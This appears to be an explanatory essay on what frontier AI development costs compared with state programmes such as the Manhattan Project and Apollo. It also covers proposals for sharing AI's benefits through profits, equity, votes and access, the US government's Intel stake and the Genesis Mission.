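# Paying for frontier AI at the scale of a state, and sharing what it produces

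## What the question is and the terms it uses

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the projects that build them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX run most of the leading projects. Their spending has grown so large that people now compare it with public budgets. Some claim that projects of this size need the resources of a state, and some that people outside the projects should get a share of what they produce. The second idea is usually called benefit sharing, and it covers giving outsiders part of a project's money, products, know-how or control.

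### What a frontier AI project consists of

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers, and for a frontier model it uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips sit in servers, fast cables join the servers into one machine, and a data centre houses, powers and cools it. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) broke down the hardware and energy costs of frontier models released up to the end of 2023. On average, 44% went on the chips, 29% on the rest of the servers, 17% on the network between them and the remainder on energy. For four well-known models, they also included the cost of researchers and engineers, which was between 29% and 49% of the full development cost when company shares were counted as pay.

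People often confuse the cost of using hardware for a training run with the cost of buying it. Chips outlast the run, so for hardware, Cottier and colleagues counted only the value the chips lost while training each model (a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year, because better ones keep arriving). By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $40 million in hardware and energy, while the machine that trained it cost about $800 million to buy. The smaller figure is the right one for judging whether a model paid for itself. The larger cost does more to keep newcomers out, because somebody has to find the money before the work can start.

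AI companies often don't own the hardware they use. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. OpenAI's rented hardware drew about 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

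Most of a developer's computing goes to work other than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that such runs took about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and other research. Developers also need computing for inference, which means running the finished model for customers. Working from press reports of Anthropic's finances, Epoch AI estimates that the company's 2025 costs were roughly 42% research computing, 28% inference and 30% staff and everything else. The total was more than twice Anthropic's revenue.

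### From cost to ownership

One argument connects paying for frontier AI with sharing what it produces, though every step of it is open to reasonable dispute. Frontier AI costs so much that few organisations can pay for it. Those who pay for it usually own it, so it has few owners. If a technology that might remake the economy has few owners, everyone else has reason to ask what they will receive.

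Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models was growing 2.4-fold a year and concluded that, if this continued, only the best-funded organisations could keep up. But Denain and Wu point out that followers can spend less than leaders, because they can read what the leaders publish, train on the output of the leaders' models, or skip failed experiments once they know something is possible. Their evidence that followers save this way is thin. A company that copies should spend relatively more on final runs and less on exploration. The Chinese developer MiniMax fits that pattern, with 23% going to final runs, but its rival Z.ai, with 12%, looks much like OpenAI. The short lag behind the leaders is better evidence. In cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* places the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, where the closed frontier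 was six or seven months earlier. So the cost barrier protects the newest models much more than those half a year old. How much that matters depends on how much of the eventual profit goes to the leader.

There is also more computing power and money outside the leading projects than the argument suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most resources together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A case study of Anthropic listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth, even with the company's computing bill near $10 billion a quarter. But Epoch AI's figures also show that in June 2026 the big cloud companies' capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips) was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months.

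The number of payers does not determine the number of owners. Customers, lenders and governments that grant subsidies all pay, but none of them owns any of the model unless it bargained for a stake. A single company can also have millions of shareholders, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom bases a proposal on that fact. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that people and governments everywhere buy into the companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work. Bostrom concedes that ownership would be very unequal. The richest 1% hold almost half of the world's wealth, and shareholdings are probably more concentrated still, so a company can have many shareholders while a few of them hold most of its value.

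A small number of owners might also earn less than people expect. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report on a proposed promise by AI firms to give away extreme profits, gives three reasons to expect a handful of dominant firms. Serving one more customer costs little, larger firms have lower average costs, and a firm may be able to use data from one field in the next. The report also gives reasons this may not happen. If skills transfer badly between fields, each industry could have its own monopoly, and if models come to need less data, holding a lot of it becomes less of an advantage. Where several firms compete hard, prices fall and much of the gain passes to customers, leaving less profit to share.

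One objection to the last step, from few owners to a problem of sharing, is that customers gain too. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) accepts that selling a technology widely can sometimes fulfill the responsibility to spread its benefits, provided the price does not exclude too many people. It also notes that many places lack the infrastructure to run advanced AI, so the objection is strong for a firm in Munich but much weaker for a clinic without reliable electricity. The objection also addresses only benefits, since low prices do not give anyone a say in what the company builds. Whether outsiders have a moral claim to the benefits or to a say is a separate question.

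### Profit, equity, votes and access

People who argue about sharing AI often mean different things by a share. An invented company, Larkfield, helps to keep them apart.

Larkfield trains frontier models and sells their use. In one year, customers pay it $60 billion, and staff, power and other running costs come to $30 billion. The company also owns chips that cost $90 billion. Its accountants spread that cost evenly over six years, which adds $15 billion to the year's costs. The remaining $15 billion is its profit as O'Keefe and colleagues use the term, meaning income before income taxes. If the accountants had assumed that the chips last three years, the yearly charge would be $30 billion and the profit would be zero, even though Larkfield would have received and spent the same cash. Who chooses the chips' assumed lifespan therefore matters to anyone promised a share of Larkfield's profits.

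Equity is ownership of a company. Larkfield has one billion shares. The founders hold 100 million, a public wealth fund (an investment fund owned by a state) holds another 100 million, and other investors hold the remaining 800 million. Each share carries an equal right to any profit the board pays out. If the board paid out all $15 billion of profit, the founders and the fund would each receive $1.5 billion, ignoring tax. The board can instead spend the money on the next data centre, in which case shareholders gain only if the share price rises. Equity can also be worth a great deal when a company makes no profit or loses money. Investors kept funding Anthropic, for example, through a year in which it spent twice what it earned.

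A shareholder's share of the votes can differ from its share of the payments. Larkfield's founders hold a special class of share with ten votes each, while every other share has one. The founders therefore have 52.6% of the 1.9 billion votes, and the public fund has 5.3%. The two receive identical payments, but the founders can choose the board by themselves. A company's charter can easily create such classes; Bostrom's 2025 sketch has classes with one, ten and a thousand votes per share. A supermajority rule, which requires more than a bare majority for certain decisions, limits what the founders can do alone. If changing the charter takes two thirds of the votes, the founders can still block any change, but they need about 267 million votes from other shareholders to pass one.

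A hospital can have access to the model without any shares or votes, by paying Larkfield for each question it sends. It cannot look inside the model, and Larkfield can raise the price or close the account. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that private firms may refuse deeper access to protect their secrets, and that socially valuable uses could go undeveloped as a result. If Larkfield handed over the weights, a hospital with the necessary chips could run and alter the model without permission, and Larkfield could not reliably get the weights back.

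*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) sorts these claims into four kinds: sharing the use of AI, its development, its profits and its governance. Governance includes more than shareholder votes, since governments also regulate companies they do not own. The paper stresses that the four aims can conflict. For example, if Larkfield published its weights, many more people could build on the model, but the company would lose some of the revenue it might have used to pay the public fund.

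### Where the idea of sharing comes from

Much of the present discussion goes back to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about AI that far exceeds human ability. Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should build such AI "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and to serve widely shared ethical ideals. For example, a firm might keep its profits up to a ceiling of, say, a trillion dollars a year and distribute everything above that to all of humanity. Since hardly any firm expects to reach the ceiling, making this promise would cost it almost nothing in expected profit. Bostrom thought the principle could start as a voluntary moral commitment and later pass into law and treaty, once someone had turned it into requirements that others could check.

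*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) sets out what good policy for a world with superintelligent AI should aim at, with allocation as one of four headings, and leaves the concrete policies to further work. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a short paper that preceded the full report, proposes one such policy. It is an *ex ante* commitment, meaning a promise that takes effect before any single firm has a serious prospect of earning the profits it covers. The appeal is that people agree more easily on how to divide profits when nobody knows who will earn them.

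O'Keefe, the paper's lead author, said in a talk that year that his project dealt with the benefits of AI and left aside who should control it. Later proposals address control too. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a venture owned by several countries, in which votes depend on investment and the United States holds 52% of them. A bill before the US Senate, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), would make certain AI companies transfer half their equity, with voting rights, to a public fund.

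### What makes an arrangement enforceable

Suppose Larkfield's chief executive announces that a tenth of the company's profits will go to the world's poor. How enforceable such an arrangement is depends on who holds the asset, who can go to court or impose a penalty, when the duty becomes binding, and who can change or repeal it.

Much depends on who already holds the assets. While the money is in Larkfield's accounts, the intended recipients have to get it out, but if an independent foundation already holds a tenth of the shares, Larkfield would have to go to court to get them back. Possession matters for physical assets too. Bostrom suggests placing an AGI company's data centres in several countries, partly so that other governments could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke the agreement.

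Someone must also have both the right and a reason to complain. The world's poor could probably not sue over a promise made in a speech, but a foundation that had signed a contract with Larkfield could sue if the company broke it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law can bind a company even to a one-sided charitable promise, although courts in California and New York still look for someone who acted in reliance on it. A tax authority is better placed than the foundation or the poor because it has its own inspectors and penalties. All of this assumes that the company still obeys courts. When a moderator asked O'Keefe about a firm so rich that the law has less power over it, he suggested basing the agreement in a country with good rule of law, and said he did not expect his project to resolve the problem.

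Fewer companies will volunteer for a duty that binds from the first year, because they give up more by accepting it, but everyone soon finds out whether it works. A company gives up little by signing a duty that starts only at profits no company has ever earned. The first real test of that duty comes when Larkfield is richer than any company in history and has the most to gain from getting out of it.

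Finally, someone can usually undo the arrangement. Larkfield's board can drop a policy at its next meeting. Shareholders can vote out a clause in the charter, and under simple majority rule the founders could do so alone. A legislature can repeal a tax after an election. Ending a contract early normally takes the other party's consent, which protects the arrangement if the foundation is independent but does little if Larkfield appoints its trustees.

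## Does frontier AI need the resources of a state?

People who say that frontier AI needs the resources of a state may mean that it costs as much as a large public programme, or that only a government can pay for it. The first claim does not imply the second, because private investors can also spend enormous sums. The second follows only if investors will run out of money or patience before the work ends, governments would then make up the difference, and nobody could get the same results for much less. Another argument, which has little to do with money, is that companies need some things that only governments can provide, such as permits and protection from foreign spies.

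### What the industry and its largest companies spend

Major US technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to an August 2026 note from the Congressional Research Service. The note also cites forecasts for 2026 of more than $1 trillion worldwide and close to $600 billion in the United States. One investment manager expects about $7.5 trillion of additional spending worldwide from 2026 through 2030, roughly the combined GDP of Japan and France in 2025. Another firm expects about $7.6 trillion over six years, an average of less than $1.3 trillion a year, compared with $1.5 trillion a year in the first forecast. Most of this spending is only planned, and companies could still cancel it.

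Company accounts give firmer figures. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, including $220 billion by Amazon. Their combined total exceeds the Congressional Research Service's figure for the United States partly because it covers spending worldwide and for every purpose, including Amazon's warehouses. Higher prices explain some of the growth. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* reports that Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's budget to the rising price of memory chips.

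Cloud companies' data centres serve thousands of customers, many of whom have nothing to do with frontier AI, so the developers' own computing bills are a better guide than these totals to the cost of a single AI project. Anthropic's bill of nearly $10 billion a quarter compares with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's bill is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI has the largest plans. In November 2025 it intended to spend about $1.4 trillion on infrastructure by 2033, an average of $175 billion a year, according to Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025). It expected revenue of just over $20 billion in 2025.

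### What one training run costs

The largest training run with a public estimate produced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The statistics website Our World in Data lists the run at about 940 septillion operations (9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>), based on Epoch AI's database. About half of the notable models in that database, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so someone may have done a larger run.

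The database's figure is in operations, but Denain and Wu use a formula that converts operations into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's top speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume the chip is Nvidia's H800, which can do 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. At 25% utilisation (the fraction of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice), it does about 8.9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations an hour, so a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take a little over a billion chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $2.1 billion. Denain and Wu's ranges for ordinary training, 15–35% utilisation and $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour, give a cost between $1.1 billion and $5.3 billion.

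This calculation is rough and could be too high or too low. OpenAI probably used newer chips, which do more work per dollar, but modern training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts, and this stage leaves the chips idle more of the time. Other estimates point to the lower end. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost figures up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, or hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027.

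Even a final training run that costs a few billion dollars is small compared with a leading developer's other spending, if final runs still take only about a tenth of its research computing, as OpenAI's did in 2024.

### The Manhattan Project, Apollo and CERN

A billion dollars was a much larger burden in 1944 than it is now, so the best comparison uses shares of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. For the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which put people on the moon, the table gives each project's most expensive year. The member states of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, share its cost. All figures are rounded.

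| | Spending in a year | GDP | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | $0.9 billion | US, $224 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1966 | $3 billion | US, $815 billion | 0.4% |
| CERN, a recent year | $1.6 billion | Member states, $25 trillion | 0.006% |
| US AI capital expenditure, 2026 | $600 billion | US, $32 trillion | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's 2025 plans, average year | $175 billion | US, $32 trillion | 0.5% |
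| Anthropic's computing, at the rate of late 2026 | $40 billion | US, $32 trillion | 0.13% |
| One run the size of GPT-6 Astra's | $1.1–5.3 billion | US, $32 trillion | 0.003–0.02% |

The American AI industry takes almost five times the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak, but this compares a whole industry with single projects. As a share of GDP, Anthropic's computing bill is about a third of Apollo's peak, and if it grew fourfold again, it would pass both programmes' peaks within a year. OpenAI would slightly exceed both peaks if it carried out its current plans. A single training run is much closer in scale to CERN, costing between eight months and a little over three years of the laboratory's budget.

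In today's prices, the whole Manhattan Project cost about $36 billion, which is less than Anthropic now spends on computing each year. But the American economy is about ten times as large as it was in 1944, so it can bear the expense more easily. Some of Anthropic's chips also serve paying customers, which the public programmes didn't have, so investors have to provide less than the full $40 billion.

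Frontier AI as an industry costs more than the great public programmes did, and the largest developers are approaching those programmes' level of spending or plan to exceed it. A government could pay for a single large training run out of an ordinary science budget, provided someone else had already built the computer and done the research.

### What the founders have said

People were comparing AI development to public programmes before spending on it reached that scale. The clearest comparisons come from Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. In May 2015, before the company existed, Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose a Manhattan Project for AI, as the journalist Andrew Marantz recounts in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. The original Manhattan Project was publicly funded, but in the email, which surfaced in Musk's later lawsuit, Altman asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up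 investor he then led, should start the AI project.

OpenAI also looked to governments for money. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays a report that Altman sought billions of dollars from the US government in 2017 and told officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, and an official called the story a sales pitch. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* describes another early idea, to have rival powers bid against each other to fund the company. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, called it a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would have to pay because holding back would look dangerous. OpenAI calls this account ridiculous and says people only discussed ideas in general terms.

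Altman has called for quite different things in public. At an event in New Delhi in June 2023, he said that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea", but he was discussing how countries such as India could improve public services (Phartiyal, 2023). In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could help to attract investment by guaranteeing loans, often called a backstop. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He added that it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure and keep the gains from it, as quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*.

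The most direct statement dates from March 2026, when Altman said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project" (Cassel, *Sam Altman wonders*). *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (Semafor, 2026) reports that he was answering questions online while OpenAI renegotiated its terms with the Pentagon. The renegotiation gave the company a reason to sound friendly to the state. The remark is also about who should build AGI, and someone can think a government should run the project, for safety or legitimacy, without believing that only a government could afford it. Investors were still paying for OpenAI at the time.

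### Whether governments would pay more than investors

In the United States, private investors, lenders and customers have so far paid for nearly all of frontier AI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations. When it needed more than donors would give, it raised money from investors and did not have to turn to taxpayers. Suppliers also seem to be holding companies back more than funders are. Microsoft had the money to spend, but in October 2026 it cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because outside firms were late in delivering computing capacity, as Fitzgerald notes.

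Funders may become less willing to wait for a return, however. *AI and the global economy* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, describes an investment surge that relies increasingly on debt, while productivity gains remain uncertain. Unlike shareholders, who can wait many years for a profit, lenders expect payments on fixed dates.

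If investors did stop, governments might not take over. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on present trends. He thinks it might be quite hard politically to put $1 trillion into one project, let alone $10 trillion, so any international project would do better to start soon, before the cost gets that high.

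MacAskill's forecast of $1 trillion is reasonable as the price of the machine needed for a training run in 2030, but much too high as the cost of using it for that run. If a run costs $1.1–5.3 billion in 2026 and the cost grows 2.4-fold a year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues measured in 2024, a run in 2030 would cost about $36–176 billion. The machine that trained GPT-4 cost about twenty times as much to buy as to use for that run. If that ratio still held, the machine for the 2030 run would cost $0.7–3.5 trillion. The price of the machine matters more for a public project that starts with no hardware, unless a cloud company is willing to rent one out.

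One trillion dollars is about 3% of US GDP. Spread over four years, it would cost a government 0.8% of GDP a year, twice Apollo's share at its peak. The United States has spent far more than that in wartime, so it could raise the money, but voters and legislators might not agree to it. Ten trillion dollars is almost a third of a year's GDP, and no peacetime government has put that much of its GDP into a single project. The four largest spenders are on course to invest nearly three quarters of a trillion dollars in 2026, although they are spreading it over many data centres.

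All this counts against the idea that governments would step in where investors give up. At the highest sums, legislators may well give up first. MacAskill allows that the US government would accept much larger costs if its leaders came to expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. But he thinks they will more likely see AI as something on the scale of electricity or the internet, in which case the chance to share the cost with other countries would matter more to them.

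### What companies need from governments besides money

Even a company with unlimited funds can't build a large data centre without land zoned for it and as much electricity as a city uses. MacAskill points out that governments can overcome these obstacles more easily than cloud companies can, by commissioning power plants, waiving environmental restrictions or ordering suppliers to redirect energy.

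Governments could also help with the supply of chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Both have to decide how far to expand years before they know how many chips they will sell, and a factory without orders would lose a lot of money. MacAskill proposes that governments commit to buying a very large number of chips at a future date, which would reduce that risk. Technology companies can place advance orders too, but a supplier has more reason to worry that a loss-making start-up will be unable to pay.

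Protection from spies is the hardest of these for a company to arrange alone. Someone who steals a model's weights gets what the developer paid to build for almost nothing. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, models should be impossible to steal "even as a result of state-level cyberattacks". A company can encrypt the weights and vet its staff, but it has no intelligence service to warn it and cannot threaten a foreign government with retaliation. If that is the right standard, it seems doubtful that any company could meet it without help from a state.

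A state can provide the permits and protection that frontier AI needs without paying for the training. British railway companies in the 1840s needed Acts of Parliament to acquire land, but private shareholders paid for the track. Police forces and intelligence agencies protect banks and arms manufacturers without owning them. Because a government can refuse a permit, though, it can bargain for something in return for granting one.

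### Falling prices help followers more than leaders

The premise that nobody could get the same results for much less is weak if "the same results" means what the best models can do today. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

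These are prices for using a model, not for training one, and Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect stand-in for what AI costs in the market. Real work also involves failed attempts and people who check the output, and those costs may fall more slowly. Nils Lehr commented on the article that investors cover AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy to users. That is probably true, but the subsidy can't explain much of the fall. Anthropic's costs in 2025 were a little over twice its revenue, so covering them all would have required prices two or three times as high, while the price of answering the exam questions fell more than 700-fold.

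Suppose checking every tax return with the best available model would cost a tax office $130 million this year. If prices fall at the average rate, the same work would cost $10 million next year and less than $1 million the year after. A country that only wants its tax returns checked has no reason to build a frontier project, because it can wait for the price to fall.

A leading developer can't wait in the same way, because it is trying to reach a level nobody has reached, so there is no cheaper method to copy. It also tends to spend whatever it saves on going further, so Anthropic's computing bill could grow fourfold a year even as the price of a given score fell. The leader also has little time to earn the money back. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level, by 66% a quarter, slowing to 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies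 can charge a premium only briefly before competition and better technology bring the price down.

Followers also spend much less on development. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai $216 million, according to Denain and Wu, against OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. Many governments and medium-sized companies could afford what MiniMax and Z.ai spent. But followers depend on someone else paying to build the leading models first. Anthropic says, for example, that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to train on them. The low cost of following makes it easier for a state to have capable AI but does not reduce what the leader has to spend. A government worried about cyberattacks also may not want to wait even half a year, since an attacker could use the newest model in the meantime.

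### What happens if the investment stops

The premise that investors could run out of patience has more support. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models AI companies as competing for a few dominant positions. A company that builds more gains partly by taking revenue from its rivals, so each company has reason to build more than is worthwhile for society. Using company accounts and published deals, the paper estimates that companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, or about three times as much if demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices bring in few extra sales. If the 1.5 ratio applied to the $600 billion of investment forecast for the United States in 2026, about $200 billion would be excess.

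The race also makes a collapse more likely and more harmful. Companies borrow to build early, and some take stakes in one another, as when a chipmaker invests in a customer that then buys its chips. If revenue disappoints, indebted companies have to sell their hardware, and the only likely buyers are other AI companies with the same problem. Hardware prices fall, everyone's losses grow, and one failure can cause others. These results come from a model in which a few winners take most of the revenue. If the market had room for many profitable suppliers, companies would have less reason to race and would overbuild less.

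The history that the Congressional Research Service cites fits this pattern. Investors put too much money into American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s and internet companies in the late 1990s, and a crash followed each time. A crash in AI would do damage far beyond the industry, because many pension funds invest in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and eight technology companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40% of its value.

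Over-investment counts against the claim that only a state can pay, because an industry that spends 50% more than it should is not short of private money. Private money could still run short afterwards, and a government might then pay to rescue lenders or pension savers, or to keep a half-built project out of foreign hands. It would be paying because the boom had ended badly, even though private money had been enough to start the work.

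A government that bought data centres after a crash might get the buildings and power lines cheaply, but it would soon have to replace most of the chips. After three years, AI chips would be worth little more than a third of what they cost. Many of the railways from the 1840s stayed useful for much longer, carrying passengers for generations after the first shareholders had lost their savings.

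## What the public gets when it pays for AI

Governments can support AI without waiting for a crash, and they already do so through grants, contracts, tax relief and other means. What the public can claim in return depends more on the form of support than on the amount. A government that gives a company $1 billion may end up owning part of it or have no claim on it at all.

### Six routes and the claims that come with them

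*Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares loans, grants and shares. A borrower has to repay a loan. A grant is in principle a gift, though it often comes with conditions. A share can bring the state a profit but doesn't guarantee one. The table adds the other common routes.

| Route | What the state gives | What it can claim | What it forgoes |
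|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Money for a project | The agreed work, and usually a licence to use inventions | Profits from the results |
| Purchase contract | A price | The product or service | A share of the supplier's other profits |
| Public computing | Time on computers | Sometimes publication of results | The fees it could have charged |
| Tax relief | Tax it would have collected | Nothing beyond ordinary tax on later profits | Revenue, some of it only for a time |
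| Loan or guarantee | Money, or a promise to repay lenders | Repayment with interest, or a fee | Any gain beyond that |
| Purchase of shares | Money | Part of any payouts and of the company's value, usually with votes | A right to get its money back |

In the United States, universities and companies can usually keep the patents on what they invent with federal grants, and the government gets a free licence for its own use. This arrangement suits a battery better than an AI model because developers rarely patent a model's weights. The government's rights to a model therefore depend on the wording of the award.

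A purchase contract is simpler because, if the price is fair, neither side owes the other anything more. In June and July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each, first with OpenAI and then with Anthropic, Google and xAI. The department bought the use of their technology, and the companies kept their models.

Tax relief is harder to see. Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI company, buys $12 billion of chips. If it must spread the cost over six years, it deducts $2 billion a year from its taxable profit, which saves it $420 million a year at the US rate of 21%. A 2025 law lets companies deduct the whole cost at once, so Larkfield can save $2.52 billion in the first year and nothing in the next five. The total is the same, but the treasury has in effect lent Larkfield $2.1 billion without interest, repaid over five years. At an interest rate of 5%, the interest-free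 loan is worth about $280 million to the company.

Loans expose the state to large losses in return for small gains. The Energy Department lent $465 million to Tesla and guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar company. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011, and taxpayers lost most of the money. Tesla repaid its loan early, and when its value later rose past $1 trillion, the gain went to its shareholders. CSIS notes that politicians who attacked the programme over Solyndra ignored Tesla's success, but the loan terms gave the state little of the gain from that success.

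A state can also get a financial claim without spending anything. The US government takes part of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for allowing the sales.

### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the US government exchanged grants it had already promised Intel, an American chipmaker, for shares in the company. It still owed Intel $5.7 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. The government agreed to pay this $8.9 billion in exchange for 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, which gave it 9.9% of Intel.

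The shares closed at $24.80 that day, so the government had a paper gain of $1.9 billion at once, as Fortune (2025) calculated. At the record close of $140.94 on 22 June 2026, the stake was worth about $61 billion, according to Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*. The price then fell by 60% in less than five months. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) gives a closing price of $57.40 on 27 November, which makes the gain:

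433.3 million × ($57.40 − $20.47) = $16.0 billion

A plain grant would have cost the same $8.9 billion and returned no cash. Compared with a grant, the public is better off by the full value of the shares, about $24.9 billion, if it can sell them at that price. Selling almost a tenth of the company quickly would probably push the price down.

The original grants, however, came with profit sharing and a right to take money back if Intel broke its commitments. The new agreement cancelled both for the $2.2 billion Intel had already received. The Commerce Department's general rules capped profit sharing at 75% of a grant, or about $5.9 billion on Intel's $7.9 billion of CHIPS grants. Profit sharing would probably have brought in nothing so far, since Intel's manufacturing business lost $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Losing the right to reclaim money may matter more, because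 that right gave the government a way to respond if Intel didn't build the factories.

The government also doesn't have all the shares yet. Intel's accounts show that 143 million were still in escrow on 27 June 2026, and Intel releases them as it receives the Secure Enclave money. By that date, the government had paid about $5.9 billion for the roughly 290 million shares it held outright.

Part of the public's gain came at the expense of Intel's other shareholders, who now own a smaller fraction of the company. Intel recorded a $12.5 billion loss on the escrowed shares in the second quarter of 2026, because their market price had risen far above the $20.47 at which it had agreed to hand them over. Nvidia later bought 214.8 million Intel shares at $23.28, as Phillips notes, which is not far above the government's price. The larger difference is that the government, unlike Nvidia, paid with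 money Intel had already won.

For all this, the public got almost no formal control. The government has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. It also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a fixed price, but it can use it only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories. The announced terms give the public no claim to Intel's chips or know-how.

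The government's informal power was much greater. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer accepted that the board could refuse but said he could not predict the consequences. Earlier that month, President Trump had called on Intel's chief executive to resign. The board found the terms unattractive but approved them two days after the lawyer's warning.

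An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, is suing the board and the Commerce Department over what he calls extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won the immediate release of the grants. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement, according to TechSpot. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. The terms of the public's claim look strong, but the way the government obtained it has made it easier to challenge.

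### The Genesis Mission and other current programmes

The Genesis Mission is the main US programme for applying AI to science. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the executive order that created it, compares the effort with the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department leads the programme, which aims to double American scientific productivity within a decade by giving researchers a shared platform of data, models and computers.

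The Genesis Mission's budget is far smaller than the Manhattan Project's. The Department of Energy has awarded $320 million to develop the platform and offered about $294 million to research teams, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Together these sums would pay for about six days of Anthropic's computing. Individual awards in the second round range from $500,000 to $16 million, according to the official listing, *The Genesis Mission* (2026). The department's *FACT SHEET* (2026) reports that the programme had 297 research projects at 369 institutions by October 2026.

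Most of the money for Genesis comes from the Department of Energy's ordinary budget, so it may be taken from other research. For 2027 the administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers, according to FedScoop. It also requested $7.1 billion, a cut of $1.1 billion, for the Office of Science, which funds much of the country's physics research (Department of Energy, *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*). Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

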